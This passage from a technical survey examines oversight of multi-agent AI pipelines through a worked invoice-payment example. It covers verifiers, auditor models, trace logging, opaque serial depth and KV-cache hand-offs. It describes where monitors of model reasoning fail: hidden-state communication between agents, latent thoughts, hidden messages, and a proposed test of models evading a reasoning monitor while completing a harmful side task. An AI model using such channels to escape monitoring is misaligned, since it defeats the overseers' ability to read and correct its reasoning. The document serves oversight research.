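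The verifier is a small statistical model, a random forest, trained on human labels. It combines 26 features of each output. Some are scores from a language model that applies criteria people wrote for that agent, some measure the agent's confidence, and others describe its position in the plan. One criterion is whether the agent had enough context for its subtask. This criterion suits stage 2 of the payment pipeline, which calculated correctly from an incomplete input.

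The verifier's average accuracy over four sets of problems was 0.88 (the paper adds a stray percent sign). This is a poor measure of how many failures it caught, because if 88% of the outputs were correct, a verifier that approved everything would have the same accuracy. The human labels were also questionable. For one of the four sets, three crowd workers labelled each of 1,975 outputs, and their agreement was only 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Sung and colleagues kept only the 973 outputs on which all three agreed, which were probably easier to judge.

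In the set of school word problems, the verifier did worst on the agent that picks out numbers from the question. This first step was also a common source of errors. The agent does much the same job as stage 1 of the payment pipeline.

To rank whole tasks for human review, Sung and colleagues combined the verifiers' scores in several ways, including taking the lowest score, the average, or an average that gives more weight to agents whose output goes to many others. No method was best everywhere, but the plain average and this weighted average were the most stable. The team tested the methods on maths problems after removing invalid plans by hand, so the results do not show how well the design handles a bad plan.

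### Program checks first, then another company's model

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studies CrossAudit, a system for checking files that a model has written. Programs first check, for example, that structured files parse, that quantities have units, and that each number in a report matches the passage cited for it. Then an auditor model reads the files and lists its objections. The auditor must come from a different company than the model that wrote the files.

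A program computes the verdict, rather than a model. If any of the program checks fails, the work is blocked regardless of the auditor's assessment. If only the auditor objects, a setting determines whether the work is blocked or sent to a person. Work that passes gets a receipt tying the verdict to the exact versions of the files and rules, which guards against using a version that differs from the one checked.

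#### Errors that agree with each other

In the experiment closest to a pipeline, Dong built a small set of files around each of 74 correct scientific programs, including a log of the run, a results file and a report. Each set had a clean copy and a faulty one. The files were inconsistent with one another in 49 of the faulty copies, and in the other 25 the same wrong value appeared in the log, the results and the report.

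The program checks caught all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent errors. The auditor model flagged 23 of those 25, usually after working out the answer from the code, and its objection was sound in 21 cases. In one case, the report gave 1000 and the auditor calculated 1. Rerunning the programs and comparing their output with the report missed four faults because the numbers were close to zero and the differences fell within the comparison's tolerance.

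Comparing the stages' outputs would not reveal the missing inspection clause, because stages 2, 3 and 4 agree with one another and with stage 1. Dong's auditor could catch consistent errors like this one because it had the code that produced the numbers. A reviewer of the payment would likewise need the contract to notice the omission.

The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean copies. Dong read those objections and found that eight identified real defects in how the test files had been built, while four were mistaken. Anyone measuring a checker's false alarms therefore needs to read them, because some may be caused by mistakes in the test.

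A similar experiment with 280 small data tables, half of them faulty, compared the auditor with a program written from each table's documentation:

| Checker | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Clean tables flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Program written from the documentation | 92 | 0 |
| Auditor model | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

The auditor caught some columns with mixed units or swapped contents that the program had missed. It caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with a shuffled column, because finding those faults requires comparing many rows.

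#### Detection rates and false alarms

Dong's results on general programming are less encouraging. Dong tested the auditor on 110 programs that had passed the visible tests for a task but failed a larger hidden set. A single reading by the auditor caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. Dong's model had produced 910 correct programs alongside the 110 defective ones, so at those rates eight readings would flag about 33 defective programs and about 146 correct ones. Pooling 20 readings from three model families caught 48.2% of the defective programs but flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

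Small changes in the auditor's instructions affected these rates. Adding one sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the number of defective programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. It may also have increased false alarms, but that estimate was too uncertain to tell. In a separate test on scientific code, the auditor received a description of the whole problem, though each program solved only one step. It flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, partly because they didn't solve the whole problem. When the description identified the step as the task, the auditor flagged only 36.0% of the correct programs, but the share of defective programs it caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. A model that reviews one stage of a pipeline therefore needs a description of both that stage's task and the pipeline's purpose.

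The study doesn't establish that an auditor from another company is better. Over eight readings, a stronger model from the same company as the program's author caught a smaller share of faults than the outside model, by 26.4 percentage points. But it raised far fewer false alarms. Its settings also made its readings nearly identical, so repeating them added little. When Dong counted minor objections as well as serious ones, the same-company model caught more faults than the outside one, 59.1% against 34.5%, with more false alarms.

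The first three model families missed 57 of the 110 defective programs on every reading. Two models reviewed those 57 cases and judged that in 44 of them the task description did not specify the behaviour that the hidden tests expected. No human rated anything in the study, and the faults in the results and data experiments were artificial. The point still applies to the payment pipeline, where a reviewer who has not been told that conditions matter has little reason to object when one disappears.

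### What a trace must contain

Checks stop some faults during a run, but any later investigation depends on what the system recorded. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. A transcript may show two messages and two replies, but investigators usually can't tell from it whether the payment service acted twice or acted once and left two records.

A more useful trace stores separate events for sending the request, receiving the service's reply, and saving the result. Suppose stage 4 sends the €48,000 and the program crashes before it records the payment. The trace then shows that the request went out and that its outcome is unknown. After restarting, the program can check with the bank or a person instead of risking a second payment or none.

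Jarmak lists seven things that a system should be able to identify without asking the worker that failed. The list comes from software development but adapts easily:

| What the record identifies | In the payment pipeline |
|---|---|
| The piece of work | Paying this invoice once |
| The inputs as they stood | The version of the contract and of the inspection record that the run used |
| The current authority to act | A number that goes up when a different worker takes over the job, so that the payment system can refuse the old one |
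| The attempt | One run of the pipeline |
| The result | The exact approval that the run produced |
| The check | Which check ran, in which version, and on which result |
| The outside effect | The transfer of €48,000 |

To test a system's records, Jarmak suggests auditing one recent piece of work that had an effect outside the system. The auditor tries to recover all seven items, finds out which part of the system holds the official record of each, and confirms that the check and the accepted result refer to the same version. The auditor also finds out whether an outdated attempt could still change anything and what the system records when it is unclear whether an action went through. The auditor then introduces a deliberate fault, such as a reply that never arrives. Finally, the auditor lists every question that can't be answered from the trace. Jarmak thinks this list is often the most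 valuable result.

For a pipeline, the auditor would repeat this for each stage and add the stage's exact input, instructions and model version. The advice is based on engineering experience and demonstrations. The studies Jarmak cites for detailed event records did not compare those records with plain transcripts under controlled conditions.

Logging more data can put privacy at risk. Jarmak points out that stable identifiers can expose sensitive relationships between users and their actions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover personal information even after an organisation has replaced names with codes. The supplier's bank details, for example, probably don't need to appear in every stage's log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records events, from evidence that can hold someone to account. Such evidence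 connects an action to the rule that allowed it, the person responsible, and a procedure that can reverse the consequences. A perfect record of the €48,000 payment doesn't help the buyer much if nobody has the authority to recover the money.

### Investigation and the law

Much of this checking depends on models continuing to exchange text. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat the investigation of incidents as part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. Based on existing research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, they judged that the properties current oversight relies on are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Taylor (2026) explains in a summary of the report that one such property is AI systems' use of text to store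 memories and communicate with other systems. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their own weights between sessions. An investigator would then have a complete record that nobody could read. The report recommends that developers track and disclose such changes and design systems so that oversight remains possible.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring of individuals, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in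 regulated products.

The Act describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it specifies their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A log could meet that description without recording every hand-off. Approving supplier invoices isn't among the listed high-risk uses, so the buyer in the example would probably have to ask for a full trace in its contract with the pipeline's builder.

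## Bounding the computation hidden between checkpoints

Between two checkpoints, a model computes in numbers that nobody reads. To write each word of a risk summary, a transformer runs the text so far through all its layers and outputs only the word. An auditor can't tell from the word how much computation produced it, but the model's design limits how much there could have been. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind express this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no point a person can read.

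Depth counts only the steps that have to wait for one another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a machine that can do several at once needs only three rounds (four additions, then two, then one), so the depth is three. Models do a lot of work in parallel, which adds nothing to their depth. A plan in which each move depends on the result of the last one needs many rounds, however much hardware is available. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some problems of this kind can't be solved in few rounds by any computation of reasonable size. On such problems, a model with few rounds between readable words should therefore have to write down part of its reasoning where an auditor can see it.

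### Measuring depth with circuits

Engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer of a model. Some would count a normalisation step, which rescales a list of numbers, as a separate layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the question by using circuits, a concept from complexity theory, although counting layers would be simpler. A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, joined by one-way wires. Each gate takes in one or two numbers and outputs one. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

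Many circuits can compute the same function f, and the depth of a model is the depth of the shallowest one:

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The definition also limits the size of the circuit. Otherwise a giant table with the right answer for every possible input would count as a circuit, and a deep model could look shallow.

A language model runs once for every token it writes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all of these runs as one large circuit, with the output of each run wired to the inputs of later runs. They treat connected models the same way, so a whole pipeline is one circuit even if several companies built its parts. The auditor then marks the readable points, which include the input, the final output and any text in between. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points that doesn't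 pass through any other readable point.

In an ordinary transformer, every token is a readable point, so the depth is that of one pass through the layers, however long the answer is. The auditor calculates this depth for the longest text the model accepts, because attention sums over all the tokens and a longer sum takes more rounds of addition.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model would mean searching through every possible circuit, which is infeasible in practice. But any circuit that computes the same function as the model gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the model's own program is already close to being such a circuit. If the bound is low, the true depth must be low too, but a high bound may only mean that nobody has looked hard for a shallower circuit.

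The search begins at a readable point and works back towards the inputs. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the greatest depth among the operations that feed it, and it stops wherever it reaches another readable point. A sum over n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because a gate can add only two numbers at a time. The bound is the highest total from any starting point.

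Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, one input per unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
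| Second hidden layer, four inputs per unit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output, four inputs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The network does 24 multiplications alone, but no path through it has more than nine steps.

For real models, the team published a program that calculates the bound from a model's code in a few seconds, even before the model is trained. Calculating it by hand can take several hours and is error-prone. On four models of Google's Gemma 3 family, the program's results were about 28% higher than the hand counts, because it misses shortcuts such as folding a final addition into a longer sum.

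### One model, two counts

Sheffield and colleagues published their own version in November 2026. They call it NLS depth, because it measures the distance between points that are rooted in natural language under their training-history rule. They also changed the gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer they give this approximation:

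NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of each hidden state, and S the number of tokens in the text. The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums in each layer. Most of these sums are over lists about as long as a hidden state, and one is over the tokens. The 17 covers shorter sums and single operations.

Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, has 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The two logarithms round to 11 and 15, so the formula gives 26 · (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues also counted the steps in detail. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of those layers takes 73 steps, 45 for attention and 28 for the part that then transforms each token's numbers separately. The other four layers read the whole text and take 79 steps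 each. Choosing the next token from a vocabulary of 262,144 takes another 32:

22 · 73 + 4 · 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had calculated 4,490 for the same model. Their gates do one simple operation at a time, while a Redwood gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU in a single step. Gemma's numbers are also 16 bits long, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and the first round of a sum can combine four numbers instead of two.

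Sheffield and colleagues also looked harder for ways to reduce the number of sequential steps, and let most of the normalisation run in parallel with other operations. The earlier count puts normalisation on the longest path, where it accounts for 82 of the 169 steps in a typical layer.

The two results are consistent, since a bound under the stricter gates also holds under the looser ones. But two suppliers who quote depths of 1,954 and 4,490 may be describing the same model. Neither number measures how many thoughts a model can have between words. A depth is useful when compared with another depth counted the same way.

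Such comparisons can reveal a change of design, because ordinary growth in model size hardly affects depth. Among open models, NLS depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three or four years. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Other designs can raise the figure much faster:

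| Design of a model | NLS depth compared with one run through the layers |
|---|---|
| Writes its reasoning as text | The same |
| Looped transformer, which repeats all its layers k times before each token | k times as high |
| Mamba, which carries an internal state along from token to token | Moderately higher |
| COCONUT, reasoning for 1,000 steps in hidden states | 1,000 times as high |

Mamba has a lower depth than its description suggests. It usually runs one token at a time, in what looks like one long chain, but a parallel calculation gives the same result in far fewer rounds. Depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, so the parallel version determines Mamba's depth.

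### Three models in a chain

Suppose that stages 1 to 3 of the payment pipeline each run Gemma 3 1B, and that stage 4 is an ordinary program that approves any payment stage 3 rated low risk. If the stages exchange text, every unreadable path stays within one stage, so the pipeline's depth is that of its deepest model, 1,954. Adding a hundred more stages of the same kind would not change it. Sheffield and colleagues apply the same rule to an agent that summarises its own history in text, keeps written notes or writes to other agents.

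If stage 1 instead passes its last-layer hidden states to the first layer of stage 2, and stage 2 does the same with stage 3, a path can run through all three models without passing through anything readable. The depths then add up to about 3 · 1,954, or 5,862, though the exact total is slightly lower because the first two stages no longer need the 32 steps for choosing a token.

Sending a readable sentence along with the hidden states would not reduce the depth, because the long path goes through the hidden states. Depth also rises if a stage reasons in hidden states before passing on its output. With 100 such steps in each of the three stages, the pipeline's depth would reach about 586,000.

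Stage 1 could drop the inspection clause as easily at a depth of 1,954 as at 5,860, because leaving out a phrase takes no long chain of computation. The bound limits elaborate hidden reasoning, such as working out over many dependent steps how to get a false invoice past the approval rule. Sheffield and colleagues hope that many worrying actions are hard to carry out without a lot of reasoning, which a shallow model would have to write out, but they accept that a model can do some harm without it.

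### Hidden content that adds no depth

A pipeline can also pass internal state without becoming deeper. When a transformer processes a new token, its tenth layer reads the keys and values that the tenth layer stored for earlier tokens. Suppose stage 2 receives stage 1's KV cache, and each layer of stage 2 reads from the matching layer of that cache. A path can climb through stage 1 to some layer, cross to the same layer of stage 2 and continue upwards. It can't go back down, so it passes through 26 layers, the same number as in a single model. The depth stays at about 1,954 if the combined text fits within the 32,768 tokens already counted.

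But the cache still carries what stage 1 computed from the whole contract, and the auditor can't read it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents that share parts of a KV cache may be able to communicate in worrying ways while the depth hardly rises.

An auditor can't calculate the combined depth of two models that share a cache without knowing which layers read from which. If layer 10 of stage 2 read what layer 20 of stage 1 had stored, the longest path would gain ten layers, or roughly 750 steps. Some looped transformers share a cache between loops, so an early loop can read what a late loop stored for the previous token. The path can then return to an early loop at every token, and the depth grows with the length of the text.

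### Counting the total hidden computation

Sheffield and colleagues suggest a further measure for such cases, the maximum computation of an opaque system. An opaque system is one or more models that interact without readable text between them. The measure counts the arithmetic operations in the largest such system, including all the work done in parallel. For the three Gemma models, the two measures give these results:

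| What the models hand over | Opaque serial depth | Largest hidden computation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,954 | That of one model |
| Last-layer states, into the next model's first layer | About 5,860 | That of three models |
| KV cache, to matching layers | About 1,954 | That of three models |

The difference between text and a shared cache, which depth misses, appears in the last column.

The measure is even more useful for large groups of agents. When a coordinator exchanges internal state with helpers that work in parallel, the longest path goes from the coordinator to a helper and back. That path is three runs long whether there are three helpers or 300, but the hidden computation grows with every helper.

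Sheffield and colleagues would prefer developers to avoid models with high opaque serial depth. If that proves impossible, they want developers at least not to build swarms of agents that communicate in internal state. They add that building a model that can reason at length in hidden states may take a lot of engineering, but connecting many copies of it could then be very easy.

An ordinary model processing a long text does about as much unreadable arithmetic as a model that reasons in hidden states, so total computation alone can't distinguish them. It also rises in direct proportion to the computation each model does, which developers increase all the time. Only very large increases are informative, such as the one from connecting many agents.

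### How much depends on what counts as readable

All these results depend on which points the auditor marks as readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) show in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* how much one such decision can change the depth. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the possible tokens by probability, as in a token superposition.

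Unlike the tokens, the lists may not be readable. The team used the DeepMind program to calculate the depth both ways and compared the results with the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose design DiffusionGemma adapts.

| Model and assumption | Depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, lists count as readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
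| DiffusionGemma, lists count as unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the lists can be called readable. At each position, they kept only the tokens the model gave a probability above 3% and replaced the rest of the distribution with a flat filler. Scores on programming, mathematics and science tests stayed the same, so the model doesn't seem to need the discarded information. Keeping the eight most likely tokens instead also preserved the scores.

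The team then examined the surviving tokens by having the model answer 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations. With the 3% cut-off, over 85% of the tokens were recognisable guesses even in the first rounds, meaning that they matched or closely resembled the token that finally appeared at that position or nearby. The eight-token version left many tokens unexplained, especially in late rounds, when the model has usually settled on one token and the other seven are mostly noise.

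This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma can work through a nearly readable channel, but weaker evidence that the released model always does, because that model still has the whole list available. A builder who wants to claim the lower depth could deploy the restricted version. Even then, the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens would pass between rounds as numbers, and some of the tokens would remain unexplained.

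The team also compared how well a monitor could work out what each model was doing from its written reasoning and answer, and found the two about equally easy to monitor. But in one small experiment, the final text did not show everything the model had used to reach its answer. The model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes solved this by first writing the 3, using it to calculate the next terms, and then replacing it. The 3 appeared only in the intermediate drafts, so a trace of a stage that runs on such a model would need to include them.

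Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth design because its original training gave the lists no clear human meaning. They consider research on reading such lists worthwhile, but expect it to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues limit their conclusion to DiffusionGemma, whose design pulls the lists towards the numbers that represent real tokens. They warn that a different design, or a lot of training that rewards only correct results, could make the lists much harder to read. An auditor who reports a depth for this kind of model should give both figures and state the assumptions behind each.

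### Where depth misleads

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, has a high NLS depth because of a routine that has little to do with hidden reasoning. Each of the model's 61 layers runs the routine twice, repeatedly rescaling 16 numbers until they are in proportion. Each run adds 100 steps, so the routine contributes 61 · 2 · 100 = 12,200 to the depth. It uses no learned parameters and hardly any computation, so it could not carry out a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call its effect on the depth a flaw in their definition. A company could justify leaving such a routine out of the count by disclosing only how much computation it does and how many learned parameters it uses. Larger gates would also help, since the whole routine would fit inside one.

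Kimi-K3 is a harder case because its attention mechanism carries a state along the text, which makes it deeper than an ordinary transformer of its size. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the same depth came from more layers.

A model's NLS depth can also stay low while the model becomes harder to follow. Reasoning that training has garbled still counts as readable under the training-history rule, so it doesn't raise depth. Training a model to do several steps of reasoning between one word and the next doesn't raise depth either, although it hides more of the reasoning. A model with low depth might also learn a skill such as hiding messages in ordinary text by training on the outputs of a model with high depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore ask developers to disclose when they train on such outputs.

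OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that a single statement about depth can settle little. In *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, a commentary on the model's launch in September 2026, Olson writes that Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", sending information through the same layers repeatedly. She also reports that, according to OpenAI, its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation graph "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

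These statements are compatible. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They think greater depth may have contributed to the decline, but the cause remains unclear. Pachocki's sentence also doesn't specify how depth is counted, or whether it refers to one token or a whole answer. The two depths could differ greatly for a model that shares a cache between loops.

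### What developers disclose

Outsiders can calculate an open model's opaque serial depth from its code, but they have to rely on the developer for a closed model's. In its September 2026 proposal, Redwood Research asked AI companies to report the rough distribution of this depth across all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Third parties would verify the reports, but they might not need to see the designs. It might be enough to interview employees and give them a way to alert the verifier in confidence.

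The proposal deals with the problem of different counting rules by having companies publish their method, apply it to open models as well, and preferably state each depth as a multiple of an open model's. It also asks for information that depth doesn't capture:

- whether agents communicate in internal state
- whether shared memories contain internal state
- whether an agent receives parts of another agent's KV cache

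A truthful answer to the last question would reveal the cache hand-off in the payment pipeline, which leaves the depth at about 1,954.

Redwood Research also wants companies to publish evidence, about every six months, on how well people can monitor their models, and to give outside experts the unredacted results. In one possible test, testers would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often it completes the side task without being caught by a monitor that reads its reasoning. They could start by simply telling the model to avoid the monitor, then train it to do so. Companies would also publish a policy on which designs they consider risky and how they weigh performance against the ability to monitor.

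A developer's report would describe its models and how its own agents communicate, but not what customers build with those models. In the payment pipeline, the builder decides what each stage passes to the next. To get a figure for the whole pipeline, the buyer would need each model's depth from its developer and a description of the hand-offs from the builder.

No developer seems to have responded to the proposal by name. Google DeepMind had already published a method, a working calculator and depths for several of its open models. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 resembles the multiple that Redwood Research asks for, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't check the comparison or convert it into a depth.

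An OpenAI team that included Pachocki (2026) studied two related measures in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026. The first is how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which Redwood Research had proposed measuring as an addition or alternative to depth. The second is how far models can control what their written reasoning contains. The team found that some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, as does a base model that predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

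The team calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Reinforcement learning does not change NLS depth, so a developer could report the same depth every six months while its models became harder to oversee.

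## When models hand over internal state instead of text

If stage 1 of the payment pipeline passes its KV cache to stage 2, an auditor can't tell by reading the cache whether stage 2 used the inspection clause. But the auditor can remove the cache, swap it for another, or replace it with text, and see whether the result changes.

### How one model passes its cache to another

Jin and colleagues' method starts with two separate caches. Stage 1 reads its instructions and the contract, then writes its output. Each of its layers stores one key and one value for each of the T tokens the stage has read or written. Stage 2 processes only its own instructions, which are the same n tokens in every run, and stores their keys and values.

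The program that runs the pipeline then joins the two caches. At each layer ℓ:

K_joined(ℓ) = [K_stage 2(ℓ) ; K_stage 1(ℓ)]

V_joined(ℓ) = [V_stage 2(ℓ) ; V_stage 1(ℓ)]

The semicolon means one list follows the other, so each layer has n + T keys and n + T values. When stage 2 starts generating text, its tenth layer compares each new query with all the keys in that layer's joined list.

The program also has to correct the positions. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with the position, so comparing a query with a key reflects how far apart their tokens are. Positions in both caches start at 1, so without a correction, the first tokens of both sets of instructions would have the same position. Jin and colleagues rotate every key from stage 1 further, which shifts its position by the length of stage 2's instructions. If those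 instructions are 200 tokens long, a clause at position 1,500 moves to 1,700. The values aren't rotated, so they need no correction.

With Qwen3-8B, skipping this correction lowered the accuracy of Jin and colleagues' full system from 73.3% to 60.0% on a set of 30 maths problems. With a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama, it lowered accuracy on a programming test from 85.3% to 31.1%.

Two models with different numbers of layers or different key lengths can't join their caches this way, because the lists don't fit together. Even models of the same shape usually can't, since each model learns its own use of the numbers during training, and one model's queries have no useful relation to another's keys. Jin and colleagues therefore use the same model throughout and assume that

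p(y | cache of s, instructions) ≈ p(y | text s, instructions)

where s is everything stage 1 read and wrote, and y is what stage 2 writes next. The two sides are only approximately equal, partly because stage 1 computed its cache without stage 2's instructions. If stage 2 had read the contract itself, after its instructions, the contract's keys and values would have reflected them.

If receiving the cache is nearly equivalent to receiving the full text, the cache can't give stage 2 much that the full text wouldn't. If a pipeline then performs much better when it passes the cache than when it passes text, this suggests that the text version passed on less material or differed in some other way.

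### Latent thoughts

Every entry in a cache of this kind belongs to a token that stage 1 read or wrote. The pipeline can log those tokens, and an auditor with the same model can recompute the cache from them. The auditor then knows which words stage 2 had access to, though not which ones it used.

LatentMAS, a published system in which copies of one model pass on their caches in sequence, adds cache entries that don't come from any text. After reading its input, an agent repeatedly feeds its last hidden state back into its first layer, as COCONUT does. LatentMAS first rescales the state to resemble an ordinary input. Each repetition adds a key and a value to the cache at every layer. The designers call the results "latent thoughts", and an agent typically produces 40 of them before the hand-off. An auditor can rerun the agent to reproduce them, but there are no words to log. Latent thoughts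 also lengthen the chain of computation that an auditor can't read, while a cache of ordinary text hardly lengthens it.

### What the reported gains compare

Jin and colleagues built systems from small groups of agents that exchange caches. In some groups one agent reviews another's work, in others several agents vote, and in others one agent plans for the rest. The headline result is an average gain of 12.0 to 16.5 percentage points over a single model across eight benchmarks, but it covers only the three Qwen3 models in the study. The gains on the two larger models were 6.3 and 6.6 points. The systems used roughly a quarter to a third of the tokens and time that agents exchanging text used, and generally took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as a single model.

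Much of the accuracy gain may have nothing to do with caches, because a further model chose which groups to use for each question. One test changed only the medium, using Qwen3-8B on 30 competition maths problems:

| Type of group | Solved with text | Solved with caches |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 15 | 18 |
| Voting | 17 | 20 |
| Planning | 16 | 20 |

The caches did better each time, but by only three or four problems.

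Jin and colleagues found a much larger difference in another experiment, in which they gave a model a worked solution with ten irrelevant sentences inserted and asked it to finish the problem. The model succeeded 47% of the time when it received the material as text and 93% when it received a cache. This result is hard to interpret because, under the team's own assumption, the same material should have led to similar results in either form, and the paper doesn't explain why it did not.

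### Swapping the cache to test its content

A cache might improve an answer because it contains useful information about the question, or because the receiving model works better with any reasonable cache in front of it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated these effects by keeping the receiver, its prompt and the size of the cache fixed while changing the cache's content. Depending on the test, the receiver got:

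- the sender's cache for the question it had to answer
- the sender's cache for a different question from the same batch of 20
- a cache from a sender that had read irrelevant facts instead of the necessary ones
- a cache filled with zeros
- a cache of random numbers with the same average and spread as the real one
- the necessary facts as text in its prompt, which confirmed that it could solve the task when it had them

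The swap between questions is the most informative control. It delivers exactly the same caches as before, only to the wrong questions, so unusual or malformed numbers can't explain a fall in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues call the difference the pairing effect:

pairing effect = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with another question's cache

The generic effect is what remains of the cache's total effect:

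generic effect = accuracy with another question's cache − accuracy with a zeroed cache

#### When only the sender has the facts

The team paired made-up names with made-up signal words to create a task the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender read four lines of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only one signal word and had to choose which of four names went with it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

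Cheng and colleagues tested three released systems this way, each with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. LatentMAS hands over the whole cache. C2C uses a trained converter to turn one model's cache into a form another model can use. KVComm hands over only selected layers, 11 of 36 in this test. Each percentage below covers 1,500 answers, from three runs over the same 500 questions.

| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | C2C | KVComm |
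|---|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| Another question's cache | 11.1% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| Cache with irrelevant facts | 24.3% | 21.3% | 23.8% |
| Zeroed cache | 1.8% | 6.0% | 24.3% |
| The facts as text | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS delivered the facts to the receiver perfectly. When the receiver was given another question's cache, its accuracy fell below chance because it followed the wrong facts. About 64% of its answers would have been correct for the other question. With the right cache, accuracy was also near-perfect on three other models and about 85% on Mistral-Nemo-12B.

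KVComm delivered a little of the information. C2C delivered none that the test could detect, although it did much worse with a zeroed cache than with real ones. An auditor who tried only the zeroed cache would have wrongly concluded that C2C was passing on the facts. Cheng and colleagues tested each system in one configuration, and they don't claim that C2C's published gains are false. The pair of models they used appears in C2C's own evaluation only as a single point on a chart.

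Stage 2 of the payment pipeline is in a similar position to the receiver in this test, so passing the whole cache between two copies of the same model could give Stage 2 the inspection clause. Finding a condition in a long contract is harder than looking up a word in a list of four, though. The team repeated the LatentMAS test with the facts in short paragraphs and again got 100%, but those paragraphs were artificial too.

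#### When the receiver can manage alone

On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question, the pairing effect almost disappeared. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on school maths, science and medical questions. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the pairing effect ranged from −0.4 to +1.5 percentage points. The LatentMAS paper had reported an average gain of 2.8% over a text version, so the team used 2.8 points as a yardstick, and statistical tests showed that the pairing effect was smaller in all seven cases. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no advantage either, but its results varied too much to show that the effect was below 2.8 points.

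The medical questions show how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| What the receiver got | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right cache | 75.2% |
| Another question's cache | 74.8% |
| No cache at all | 64.2% |
| Zeroed cache | 60.5% |

Having a cache raised the score by 11 points, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. Part of the gain came from formatting. The scoring program couldn't read 554 of 2,500 answers when the receiver had no cache, compared with 34 when it had the right one. On the science questions, however, the right cache lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's score from 95.6% to 88.3%.

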